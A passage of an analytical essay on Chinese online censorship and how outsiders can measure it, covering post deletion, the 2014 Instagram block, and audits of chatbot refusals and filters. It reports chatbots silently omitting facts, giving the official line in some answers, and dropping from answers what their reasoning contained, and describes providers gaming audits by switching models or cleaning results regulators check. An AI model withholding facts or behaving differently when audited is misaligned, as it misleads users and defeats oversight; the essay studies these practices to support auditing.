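posts of each kind. If *σ* is 1.5, which means that about a third of posts get either more than 4.5 times the typical number of views or less than 1/4.5 of it, *n* is 74. With 100 posts of each kind, roughly the number the planned TikTok experiment will upload for each text, she could reliably detect a cut of about 45 per cent. Smaller cuts would usually escape her. For a deleted post, by contrast, a single visit is enough to notice the loss.

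Observers without such an experiment look for unusual ratios of comments to likes. In July 2026 England beat France 6–4 at the World Cup, and the score matched the usual shorthand for 4 June. HRIC noticed that a state television video about the match on Douyin had 197,000 likes but only 80 comments, and took this as a clear sign of comment control. That seems likely, but the broadcaster's other videos from that week would show whether the ratio was unusual for it. Even an unusual ratio would not show whether Douyin or the broadcaster was limiting comments.

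### The Instagram block

The best evidence on why a censor would care whether people notice comes from a case of obvious censorship. China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, 2018) examines how Instagram's users responded.

Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China in September and October. After China blocked Instagram, anyone posting from the mainland needed a tool such as a VPN, which routes traffic through a computer abroad. The sample averaged 6,368 users a day before the block and 3,376 after it, so about 53 per cent carried on. From this, they estimated very roughly that between 8 and 16 million people got round the Great Firewall to keep using Instagram.

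Many people had apparently just learned to use a VPN. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. With a VPN, people could also reach sites that China had blocked for years. The rate of new Twitter sign-ups from the mainland rose by more than 600 per cent, and blocked pages on Chinese Wikipedia, including pages about the Tiananmen killings, got about 160,000 extra views.

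The protests themselves probably did not drive people to Twitter. They had begun three days before the block without much effect on mainland sign-ups, and Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, where interest in the protests must have been at least as strong. The new users were not especially political either. Almost 80 per cent of the first accounts they followed were about entertainment, the arts or sport, although by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Among people who had joined in the week after the block, about three times as many discussed Liu Xiaobo's death in 2017 as normal sign-up numbers would predict.

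Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People wanted their photographs back, and the tool that restored them also unblocked everything else. The effect does not depend on anger at the censors, so the study does not show that people who notice a deleted post will rebel, or even download a VPN. Losing one post does not take away a service that someone uses every day. The gateway effect does give the state a reason to prefer removals that do not disrupt people's habits, such as selective filtering inside a domestic app.

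The effect may also be smaller now. Hobbs and Roberts expected it where censorship is sudden, substitutes are poor and the state rarely punishes people for evading it. Batke and Edelson describe a programmer who had to pay more than a million yuan for using a VPN, and others who went to jail. But a blunt block could still backfire if it hit something that millions of people relied on and could not replace.

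### Fewer traces and stranger mistakes

Automation can make censorship harder to notice because a filter can block a post before it has any readers. Lingua Sinica describes a removal that people did notice. When the United Nations released a video about democracy on the Chinese site Bilibili, one user joked that democracy meant being able to disagree about the video without losing the comment. The comment soon vanished, but people who had seen it documented and shared its disappearance. If a filter had rejected the joke on submission, only its author would have known. A filter also need not show anything when it blocks a post, whereas a chatbot has to display some reply.

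Researchers can also miss content that is blocked before it appears. Citizen Lab's *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity* (2015) found that the pattern of deleted WeChat posts differed from King and colleagues' results, and offered as one possible explanation that automatic review had kept some kinds of content from ever appearing.

On the other hand, filters make mistakes that people would not, and the users affected notice. With the false positive rate assumed earlier, more than nine in ten of the posts a filter catches are harmless. If the platform tells users when it censors them, most of those it tells never meant to write anything sensitive. In October 2026 China Digital Times reported that WeChat and QQ had permanently suspended users for posting "Lately, I've grown used to quiet, uneventful days." The usual Chinese words for "lately", "used to" and "quiet" each contain one character of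 Xi Jinping's name, which is probably what the software matched. Some users may well have known this and posted the sentence as a joke. A human censor might have missed the joke, but would also have been less likely to suspend someone who meant the sentence literally.

In an essay that HRIC summarised in July 2026, a WeChat blogger described how the system flagged readers' apparently innocuous comments as violations. The blogger knew that the platform had blocked the comments and was citing its rules, but could find no logic in the choices. A keyword hidden across neighbouring words could produce that impression, as could a classifier that scored whole comments, and the people running the classifier might not be able to explain a particular rejection either. Mistakes like these make censorship easier to notice, but they also obscure its aims.

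Being noticed does not always hurt the censor, either. Tony Zirui Yang found that censoring everyday content makes censorship seem normal, which suggests that frequent silly errors could dull people's reactions. Complaints about deleted essays irritated one of Shen's readers, who felt that everyone knew the rules and nothing would change them.

The known cases cannot show which effect is larger, because a case becomes known only when somebody notices it. The state is open about the scale of removal. Zhuang Rongwen, a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, wrote in an article translated by Cowhig (2026) that campaigns between 2021 and 2025 had removed 828 million items, or nearly 14 million a month. That total covers all "illegal and undesirable" material, much of which is probably not political. By comparison, *Deleted articles added to China Digital Times' 404 archive in September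 2026* (2026) counts 31 articles for the month, mostly from WeChat, and warns that they are only a small fraction of what disappears.

Automation almost certainly makes censorship harder for readers to notice, because they won't notice the absence of a post they never saw. Whether authors notice depends largely on what the company chooses to tell them. On one day in February 2022, WeChat notified Shen every time it deleted a comment. The notifications, which he found overwhelming, then stopped, but the comments kept disappearing.

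## Censorship inside chatbots

When a platform deletes a post, a copy may survive elsewhere. A chatbot writes each answer afresh, so the user has no original to compare it with. The chatbot may apologise, change the subject or write a fluent paragraph that omits the main point, and the user may not realise that anything is missing.

China regulates chatbots much as it regulates platforms. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and banned content that incites subversion or separatism. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed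 this process in 2024. Withholding an answer to satisfy these rules is political censorship in the same sense as deleting a post.

### Where an answer can go missing

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text. If censors had already removed most accounts of Liu Xiaobo from that text, a model asked who he was might give a vague or false answer. Pan and Xu recorded a Chinese model describing him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

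Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. At this stage they can train it to apologise or give the official view when someone asks about Liu, even if it could otherwise state the facts. A reply that declines to answer is called a refusal.

Finally, the company that runs the chatbot can add filters, which are separate programs like those that check users' posts. These filters can check the question, the web pages the chatbot finds, or the answer as the model writes it.

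| Where the answer goes missing | What the user tends to see | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Censored training text | A vague or false answer | Supply the missing text, or compare with a model trained on other text |
| Later training | An apology or the official line, often on some attempts only | Run the model without the company's filters, or compare it with the model its developers started from |
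| Filter on the question | The same block on every attempt | Read the data that the service sends |
| Filter on search results | A block after the search starts | Read the data that the service sends |
| Filter on the answer | An answer that stops or vanishes | Compare the data sent with the page displayed |

Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly helps to distinguish refusals caused by a filter on questions from those the model learned in later training. A filter normally treats the same question the same way every time, while a model's own replies vary. A model that refuses a question 60 per cent of the time has about an 8 per cent chance of refusing it five times in a row, and less than a 1 per cent chance of refusing it ten times in a row.

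### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu measured how much more often Chinese models refuse to answer than American ones do. The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The American models were Meta's Llama 2, an "uncensored" variant of it, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The 145 questions all began "Please tell me about". The subjects came from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually, and events that King and colleagues had found censored on social media. The researchers put each question to each model in 100 separate conversations, although they could not get that many from Ernie Bot.

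When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. Pan and Xu identified refusals by looking for short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This method agreed with human judgement more than 90 per cent of the time. Their list also included "I do not know", so some of these refusals may have been admissions of ignorance.

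The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals. But Pan and Xu's supplementary figures show that much of this gap comes from GPT-4o, whose answers averaged nearly 1,000 characters. DeepSeek's averaged about 400, roughly the same as GPT-4's and more than Llama 2's.

Comparing each model's answers with its own answers on less sensitive subjects gives better evidence. Thirty of the 145 questions were on such subjects, and DeepSeek's answers to them averaged about 590 characters. Its answers to the full set were about 31 per cent shorter on average. The reduction was 23 per cent for Ernie Bot, 20 per cent for BaiChuan, 2 per cent for ChatGLM and 1 to 12 per cent for the American models.

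The last measure was the share of replies that were completely inaccurate, meaning that they missed the key facts. This share was about 22 per cent for DeepSeek, about 8 per cent for BaiChuan and 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. BaiChuan's figure is in the American range only because it refused to answer so often. If its figure is a share of all replies, about one in five of the answers it did give was completely inaccurate.

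Some of these answers disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China described him that way. Others avoided the point. One model described internet censorship as lawful management that creates "a clean space" and did not mention the Great Firewall. The false biography of Liu is an example of a third type, fabrication, which is the hardest to interpret because language models also invent facts about obscure people of no interest to censors.

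### Does missing text explain the gap?

Pan and Xu used the 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the Charity Law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, to test other explanations for the gap. If the Chinese models had refused more because they were technically weaker, or because Chinese customers wanted something different, they should have refused these questions too. But here the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller.

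This rules out general weakness fairly well as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out gaps in the training text. The researchers had checked that information on the 30 subjects was available on Baidu, a censored search engine, so a model trained on censored text would have had plenty to learn from on those subjects and much less on the others.

To test for the effect of missing text, the researchers also asked every model except Ernie Bot the questions in English. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The comparison helps, though asking in English doesn't remove the influence of censored Chinese text, because a model learns from text in every language.

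The refusals are better evidence against the missing-text explanation. A model trained on little text about a subject tends to make something up, whereas "I'm very sorry" is the kind of reply that developers train into a model or a filter inserts. Missing text could plausibly explain many of the inaccurate answers, but probably not a refusal rate of 60 per cent.

Release timing also suggests that regulation increased refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might explain the difference instead. They don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

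Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023 and the fourth from early 2025, so these percentages may be wrong for the models available in late 2026. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports outright refusals and evasive answers in a more recent benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty, so the behaviour did not end with the first generation of models.

### Answers that had already arrived

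Pan and Xu sent their questions through APIs, so they did not see exactly what the public sees on a chatbot's website. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied five public websites in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026): Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen.

The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 questions likely to trigger it, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Over a week in March 2025, a program typed each of the 240 versions into each website five times, always in a new chat. The researchers also recorded the data travelling between their computer and the company's server. The connection was encrypted, but they controlled one end of it, so they could read everything that arrived and compare it with what the page displayed.

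Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. These shares range from 6 to 78 per cent even though the services are subject to the same law, and keyword lists used to differ between companies in much the same way. The study counted only filter blocks, so a low figure doesn't prove that a service is open. Doubao's model may have given the official line in unblocked answers.

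All five services filtered both questions and answers, and Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some chats after the web search. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question before answering, it did so on all five attempts. Filters on answers were much less consistent. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked an answer to a particular version of a question, only 29 involved a block on every attempt. This is to be expected, because the model wrote a different answer each time and the filter may have blocked some wordings but not others.

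Companies usually send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, so that the user doesn't have to wait. The filter may therefore block an answer only after most of the text has reached the user's computer. When Qwen was asked "Who is the leader of China?", its server sent a short answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed a warning about inappropriate content. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the blocked answers that arrived were on average nearly as long as complete ones. Baidu-Chat sent the full answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two.

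When a service blocked a chat after searching, its server had already sent the search links as well. Kimi sent an average of 27 links per question and DeepSeek sent 18. Some of the links the services found led to sites that the Great Firewall blocks, including Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and China Digital Times.

DeepSeek let through only 22 per cent of its replies after completing a search, compared with 88 per cent when it ran no search. The search results may have triggered the filter, but the service controlled when searches ran and may have searched mainly for the most sensitive questions. A researcher would have to send the same questions with search on and off to separate the two explanations.

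This method identifies with near certainty the layer that blocked an answer. The model had produced the answer, so neither missing text nor trained refusal can explain why the user didn't see it. The method is also needed to interpret what appears on the screen, because DeepSeek's filter on questions displayed no warning and users could not distinguish its blocks from refusals written by the model.

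The model's own refusals were rare by comparison. Ablove and colleagues list 57 in about 6,000 attempts, and a question that drew a refusal typically did so in only three of five attempts. They also noticed that Qwen distorted one of its five answers about why the foreign minister Qin Gang had lost his post. That answer described a normal rotation of officials, while the other four mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. If a chatbot gives the official version one time in five, a tester who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of missing it and would need to ask 14 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

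The researchers got similar results from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, but did not test from mainland China. All five companies changed their services during 2025, so the details have probably changed again since.

### Refusals that come from training

Researchers can isolate the effect of later training by comparing two models that began as the same model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compares Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of that Llama model that DeepSeek trained further to reason step by step. Both models had therefore learned from the same original text.

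Most audits use a fixed list of questions, so they can't find forbidden subjects that nobody thought to include. Rager and colleagues wrote a program that gets a model to name subjects it might refuse to discuss, sends requests about each one, and records the subject as forbidden if the model refuses at least half of them. The program then uses those subjects to look for others.

They first tried the program on Tulu-3-8B, a model whose refusal training is public. It found 83 per cent of the 36 subjects that the developers had trained the model to refuse, while asking the model for a list found 77 per cent. With DeepSeek-R1-70B, the program found the China-related subjects that asking for a list failed to reveal, including Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, protests and the Chinese political system. Llama answered questions on these subjects.

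This is good evidence that the later training introduced the refusals, since missing text would have affected both models. But it can't show that DeepSeek intended each refusal. Rager and colleagues point out that a model can generalise from its training and refuse subjects its developers never considered.

Traces of this training can survive an attempt to remove it. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1-70B to answer freely, and the standard version did. A compressed version, which takes less computing power to run, refused to discuss ten groups of subjects that the standard version would discuss. Perplexity had tested the standard version but was giving customers the compressed one. It fixed the compressed version by 8 April 2025. An audit therefore has to test the version that people use.

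### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and DeepSeek shows it. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for information that appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They asked DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times' archive of censored articles.

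Only 12 topics produced an error message or a blank reply. For the rest, the researchers calculated

relevance score = (topic words that appear in the answer / topic words that appear in the reasoning) × 100

A topic scores 25 if all four of its words appear in the reasoning and only one appears in the answer. Seventy-two topics, about 11 per cent, scored zero because the reasoning discussed them but the answer contained none of their words. Topics about legal institutions, politics and history scored lowest.

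None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, had a zero score. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, even if the true rate of zeros for such topics were also 11 per cent, a sample of 20 would contain none about one time in ten. The comparison topics also had nothing to do with China, so the test can't determine whether zero scores are linked to political sensitivity or to Chinese topics in general.

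Qiu and colleagues then passed R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. For 52 topics, the word "transparency" appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's. This could be censorship, but the words most often missing from R1's answers included "dimension" and "objective", which suggests that the differences are partly due to writing style. The method also misses anything that training has kept out of the reasoning itself.

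### Handing the model the text

A test can rule out ignorance as the reason for a model's refusal by giving the model the facts. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that gives models Wikipedia pages and asks them to repeat the text word for word. It uses 3,121 pages on 421 subjects and runs about every two weeks.

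In the summer of 2025, DeepSeek refused about 31 per cent of the pages on 20 subjects that are sensitive in China, in both English and Chinese. GPT-4.1 refused 4.9 per cent of them and GPT-5 0.4 per cent. Many of DeepSeek's refusals were an error message, "Content Exists Risk". Its decisions differed between rounds on only seven pages in English and three in Chinese, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1. This consistency suggests a filter more than a refusal learned in training.

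Repeated testing can also reveal changes that a company has not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent, though with only about ten pages per subject, that is roughly four more refusals. When a similar rise appeared for abortion, the researchers sent some of the pages another 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times out of 100, although it had never refused it in the regular rounds. With a single attempt per round, researchers can therefore mistake chance for a change in policy, or miss a refusal that is common.

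The studies of DeepSeek give very different refusal rates:

| Study | Request | Result for DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, February–March 2025 | Comment on 646 censored topics | 2% error or blank, 11% off topic |
| Ablove and colleagues, March 2025 | Answer 80 questions in three versions on the public website | 37% blocked at least once in five attempts |
| Pan and Xu, 2025 model | Answer 145 questions | About 36% refused |
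| Dai and colleagues, summer 2025 | Repeat pages on 20 sensitive subjects | About 31% refused |

These figures can differ without contradicting one another because the studies gave DeepSeek different tasks, used different versions of it, and defined refusal differently. A request to comment on a "social issue" is easier to answer blandly than a request to describe Liu Xiaobo, and a whole Wikipedia page contains many more words that might trigger a filter than either request. No single percentage describes how much DeepSeek censors, and a rise from one study to the next is not evidence that censorship has tightened.

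### Censored text in Western models

Western chatbots let researchers study the effects of training text separately from those of Chinese regulation, because their makers don't need Beijing's approval to offer them outside China. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic between November 2024 and January 2025.

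Researchers asked each model to "tell me about" a subject in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. The two questions had the same words and grammar, so translation could not explain differences between the answers. The subjects were 582 censored keywords, 500 political prisoners and 65 political, religious and American topics, with 491 random nouns as a control. They asked each question ten times.

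The clearest example concerned the Uyghurs. In Simplified Chinese, ChatGPT described their language and festivals and mentioned some tension with the Han majority, while in Traditional Chinese it described camps, surveillance and genocide.

The overall results are more mixed. The researchers compared the two sets of answers for how opinionated they were, how closely they resembled censored text and which adjectives they linked to each subject. For questions in Chinese, 11 of the 21 comparisons across the seven models showed the expected difference. In five of those 11, the same model also showed a difference on the random nouns, which no censor had targeted, so the other six are better evidence.

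Refusals were mostly more common in Traditional Chinese, with 9,835 across the models compared with 7,850 in Simplified Chinese. Ahmed and colleagues counted a significant gap in either direction as possible evidence of bias, but censored training text doesn't obviously explain why a model would refuse more often in the less censored script. Questions about sex drew the most refusals, so ordinary safety training probably explains many of them.

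Censored text has reached the data that developers draw on. The researchers searched Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web, and found pages from 325 of 326 Chinese government and state media sites. But they don't know exactly what each company trained on, and cultural differences between the places that use the two scripts could produce some of the same patterns.

A slanted ChatGPT answer is a side effect of censorship elsewhere. Because of that censorship, a user in Toronto who asks in Simplified Chinese may get a less informative answer. The answer is not itself censorship by the definition used for posts, because OpenAI withheld nothing at a state's request.

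### Whose decision it was

Every large chatbot refuses some requests, so a refusal alone isn't evidence of state censorship. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) separates "global" censorship, where DeepSeek-R1 and comparison models such as OpenAI's o1 and Llama all refuse, from "local" censorship, where only R1 does. Shared refusals, such as refusing to help build a bomb, reflect common caution. If only R1 refuses to discuss a protest in Beijing, the reason is probably its developer or the rules it works under.

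In the AI Watchman data, OpenAI's separate content filter flagged subjects that are sensitive in China more often than any others. Its most common reason for flagging them was violence, which accounts of persecution naturally contain, so the high flag rate is not by itself evidence of deference to Beijing.

The reasons models give for refusing are little help in finding the cause. GPT-4.1 once declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, citing its length, yet it repeated longer pages in more than 380 other cases. Dai and colleagues treat such explanations as wording the models have learned to produce, not as evidence of why they refused.

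Omissions are harder to attribute to censorship than refusals are, because every short description leaves most things out. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, call a refusal "hard" censorship and the silent omission of a viewpoint "soft" censorship. They looked for both in models' descriptions of political figures. A researcher has to show that a model omits one kind of fact more often than comparable models do. Even then, a gap in its training text could produce the same pattern.

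A refusal that only Chinese models make may still go further than the state requires. DeepSeek and Qwen blocked answers about who leads China, which the government has no reason to hide, probably because a filter reacted to Xi's name. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao. Companies may accept such mistakes for the same reason that platforms remove too many posts.

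However, the regulator has confirmed that it wants political filtering. Pan and Xu quote its report on a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, which praised companies including 360, a Chinese security firm, for improving how accurately their models block "politically sensitive and pornographic content". The report shows that the state demanded the filters, but not which answers it wanted blocked.

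## What outsiders can still audit

Researchers who study chatbots can ask as many questions as they like and read every reply. Researchers who study posts have less access, and automation seems to threaten what they have left. The pessimistic argument runs like this:

- An audit needs traces, such as deletion notices or copies of removed posts.
- Models remove posts before publication, so they leave no traces.
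- A model contains no list of forbidden words, so nobody can write down its rules.
- The operator can change the model at any time without telling anyone.
- Outsiders therefore cannot audit censorship any more.

Auditability is how well outsiders can determine a censor's rules and error rates and state the uncertainty in their findings. The argument is mostly right about auditing rules but too pessimistic about measuring how often a platform removes a given kind of post.

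Researchers need traces of censorship only when they study other people's posts. A researcher who submits her own post has the original and can check from a second account whether it appeared. In 2013, King and colleagues used this method to detect posts that sites never published.

Software also doesn't block every post before publication. Chen, the reviewer whom Wang interviewed, works for a company that normally publishes posts before reviewing them, and hundreds of posts about Sun Meihua were public in September 2026 before they became inaccessible. But nobody outside the platforms knows what share of removals happens before publication, and that share may be growing.

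Even when a filter uses a classifier or language model instead of explicit rules, a researcher can measure what it does without knowing how it decides. In a black-box audit, she submits inputs and records outputs without seeing the system's code, weights or rules. She might find that a forum blocks 40 per cent of posts about land seizures and 5 per cent of posts about potholes. She still couldn't predict whether the forum would block a particular post, but other researchers could check her figures.

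Unannounced changes can put such figures out of date, so auditors have to repeat their tests. Dai and colleagues test chatbots about every two weeks. Their system confirmed a change OpenAI had announced, finding that GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all subjects. It also detected a change OpenAI had not announced, when GPT-5 began refusing pages about medication abortion in early September 2025.

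A platform may change its filtering during a long audit. If it blocks 10 per cent of test posts in the first half and 50 per cent in the second, the average of 30 per cent describes neither period. Submitting the different kinds of post over the same period, in random order, at least keeps the comparison between them fair.

### How many posts an audit needs

A black-box audit estimates a removal rate from a sample, so its precision depends on how many posts the researcher submits. To compare two kinds of post with removal rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, she needs about

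*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

posts of each kind. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices. A 5 per cent significance level means that the test reports a difference that doesn't exist only one time in 20. Power of 80 per cent means that it detects a real difference of the stated size four times in five.

For removal rates of 2 and 4 per cent, the part in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0384 = 0.058. Dividing by 0.02², or 0.0004, gives 145, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 1,140 posts of each kind. The last column of the table assumes six posts per account, as in the 2013 experiment.

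| Removal rates to tell apart | Posts of each kind | Posts in total | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 80 | 160 | 27 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 400 | 67 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 2,280 | 380 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 47,000 | 7,800 |

King and colleagues submitted 1,200 posts from 200 accounts. An experiment with that many posts, split into two equal groups, can reliably distinguish a censorship rate of 2 per cent from one of about 5 per cent, but not from one of 4 per cent. They mainly found that posts about protests were censored 20 to 40 percentage points more often than other posts, a difference that a much smaller experiment could detect.

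The small rates in the last row matter most to ordinary users. If a platform receives 100 million posts a day and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of them, it blocks about 100,000 harmless posts a day. A cautious company that doubled this rate after a fine would block another 100,000 a day, and a researcher would need 47,000 test posts to have a good chance of detecting the change.

An outsider can still easily set an upper limit on the rate at which harmless posts are removed. If she submits *n* harmless posts and they all appear, the true removal rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. So 300 posts with no removals would put the rate below about 1 per cent, and 3,000 below about 0.1 per cent.

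In 2013, King and colleagues' assistants wrote every post by hand. At 100 posts a day, one writer would need 470 working days to write 47,000. Finding the accounts would be harder, because each would have to belong to a real person the police could identify. Almost 8,000 people in China would have to take that risk, and even the 380 needed to distinguish 2 per cent from 4 per cent would be a lot to ask. Legal risk therefore limits the precision of a posting experiment more than the effort of writing does.

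### Posts written by machines

A language model could write 47,000 posts in an afternoon and vary one feature at a time more consistently than a team of assistants. Ze and colleagues considered having bots publish posts that their program predicted Weibo would censor, to check those predictions, but left this for future work.

Machine-written posts would not reduce the number of accounts needed, and they would add problems of their own. One is that posts written from the same prompt resemble one another, so a filter will tend to treat them alike. If each prompt produces *m* posts of one kind, the sample is worth only

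*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

independent posts, where *r* measures how similarly the filter treats posts from the same prompt, from 0 (no more alike than any two posts) to 1 (always the same). Suppose a researcher writes 100 prompts, gets 470 posts from each, and *r* is only 0.05. Her 47,000 posts are then worth about 1,900, which is too few even to distinguish 2 per cent from 4. Using a few accounts to publish many posts each causes the same problem, because a platform may treat everything from one account alike.

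A platform might also hold the posts because they read like spam from a bot. If it did this equally to both kinds of post, the researcher could still compare them, but she would overestimate how much it censors ordinary people. She also could not be sure that the posts resembled what people try to publish, because a language model has learned mostly from published text. King and colleagues' writers had the same problem, since they modelled their posts on published ones.

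The ethical problems of the 2013 experiment would also be worse at this scale. Tens of thousands of invented opinions about a village protest would mislead readers and could draw police attention to the real village. These opinions could also change the filter, since companies such as Baidu retrain their software on reviewers' decisions.

Machine-written posts are therefore most useful in small numbers, for carefully matched pairs on subjects where a researcher already expects large differences.

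### When a platform recognises the auditor

When auditors create hundreds of new accounts that post on the same few subjects, a platform can easily spot them. If it treats those accounts differently from its other users, the audit measures only how the platform treats auditors.

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) give the example of a social media company that uses a model to remove harmful posts. The company could switch to a more lenient model that appears unbiased during an audit, then switch back afterwards. Regulators often make this easier by announcing audits in advance.

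Meta did something similar with its Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. According to a Reuters investigation published by Carrier Management (2025), the company realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library to test how well it tackled scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names most searched for in Japan, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. This removed real scams, but it also made the results that regulators saw look cleaner than the rest of the library.

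Hiding a bias from an auditor can take very little effort. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the minimum number of answers a company has to change:

changes needed ≥ (true gap − tolerated gap) × size of the smaller group

Their work concerns unequal treatment of groups of people, but the formula also applies to kinds of post. Suppose an auditor submits 200 critical and 200 supportive posts, and the platform would normally remove 30 critical and 10 supportive ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. To reduce the gap to 5 points, the platform needs to let through 10 of the 30 critical posts it would have removed. To hide one point of the gap, it needs to change two of its 400 decisions.

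An auditor can catch this by including posts whose normal treatment she already knows, perhaps because an ordinary user has published the same text. If the platform changes *m* of *n* decisions and she has *k* such posts, which it cannot tell apart from the others, then

chance of catching a change = 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*

An auditor with 20 known posts among 400 has about a 10 per cent chance of catching a platform that changes two decisions and an 88 per cent chance of catching one that changes 40. She has to keep the known posts secret, because a platform that knows what she expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove.

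Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit inside a larger set of cases. The company has to label all of them, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor retrieve the answers she wants without revealing which ones they are. The company doesn't know which answers she will retrieve, so to cheat it must falsify many more of them, which makes it more likely to be caught. The method only works if the auditor can force the company to take part. A national regulator might be able to do this, but a foreign academic studying Weibo can't.

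*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes training a detector to judge from a single answer whether a company is being honest. The experiment used 1,500 small simulated classifiers with five input features each, so it doesn't show whether the detector would work on a filter that reads Chinese posts.

Chinese platforms probably have little reason to deceive foreign researchers, but they have much more reason to impress the Cyberspace Administration, which has commissioned its own system of test posts. A platform that learned to recognise these posts might remove them at once while treating other users' posts more leniently. A researcher whose new accounts looked like the regulator's would then overestimate censorship. There is no published evidence that a Chinese platform does this, but the possibility is one reason to compare new accounts with long-established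 ones.

Recruiting volunteers with ordinary accounts makes an audit harder to recognise but exposes it to infiltration. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that secretly cooperates with one of several auditors, who then corrupts the combined result. A volunteer in China who worked for the police could also identify the others.

### Watching without posting

Researchers can still audit a platform by observing it, without submitting test posts that it could detect. For their 2025 study of Weibo's location labels, Leo Yang Yang and Yiqing Xu used a program to monitor 165 government and media accounts, which averaged 12.7 million followers, from 18 April to 9 May 2022. The program recorded each new post and its first page of comments, up to 20, every five minutes for a day and then daily for ten days.

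On 28 April, Weibo began showing every user's location 16 minutes after announcing the change. For about 12 hours it also mistakenly showed locations on older comments. The program recorded those locations, so the researchers could compare where commenters were before and after the change.

The government had presented the labels partly as a way to curb malign influence from overseas, but overseas users did not withdraw. Their comments on international news briefly rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post. Comments on local news by people from other provinces fell from 6.10 to 0.42 per post and stayed low, and the share of critical comments fell too. Comments by people in the province itself fell just as steeply at first, from 1.85 to 0.15 per post, but recovered faster. The researchers doubt that fear of the state was the main reason, because it should have made people most cautious about their own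 province. They found a sharp rise in insults about where commenters came from.

The program could not have recorded comments that a filter blocked, or most of those that censors removed within seconds. The researchers' description of the comments as uncensored is therefore too strong. But the missing comments matter less here than in a study of censorship. If a filter stops a share *q* of the comments submitted,

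comments visible after / comments visible before = [(1 − *q*) × submitted after] / [(1 − *q*) × submitted before]

and the (1 − *q*) cancels out, as long as the filter treats comments the same way in both periods. A filter that stops three comments in ten would have no effect on the ratio. The researchers report that the rate of censorship was stable across the change, although they could only check this for removals they could see.

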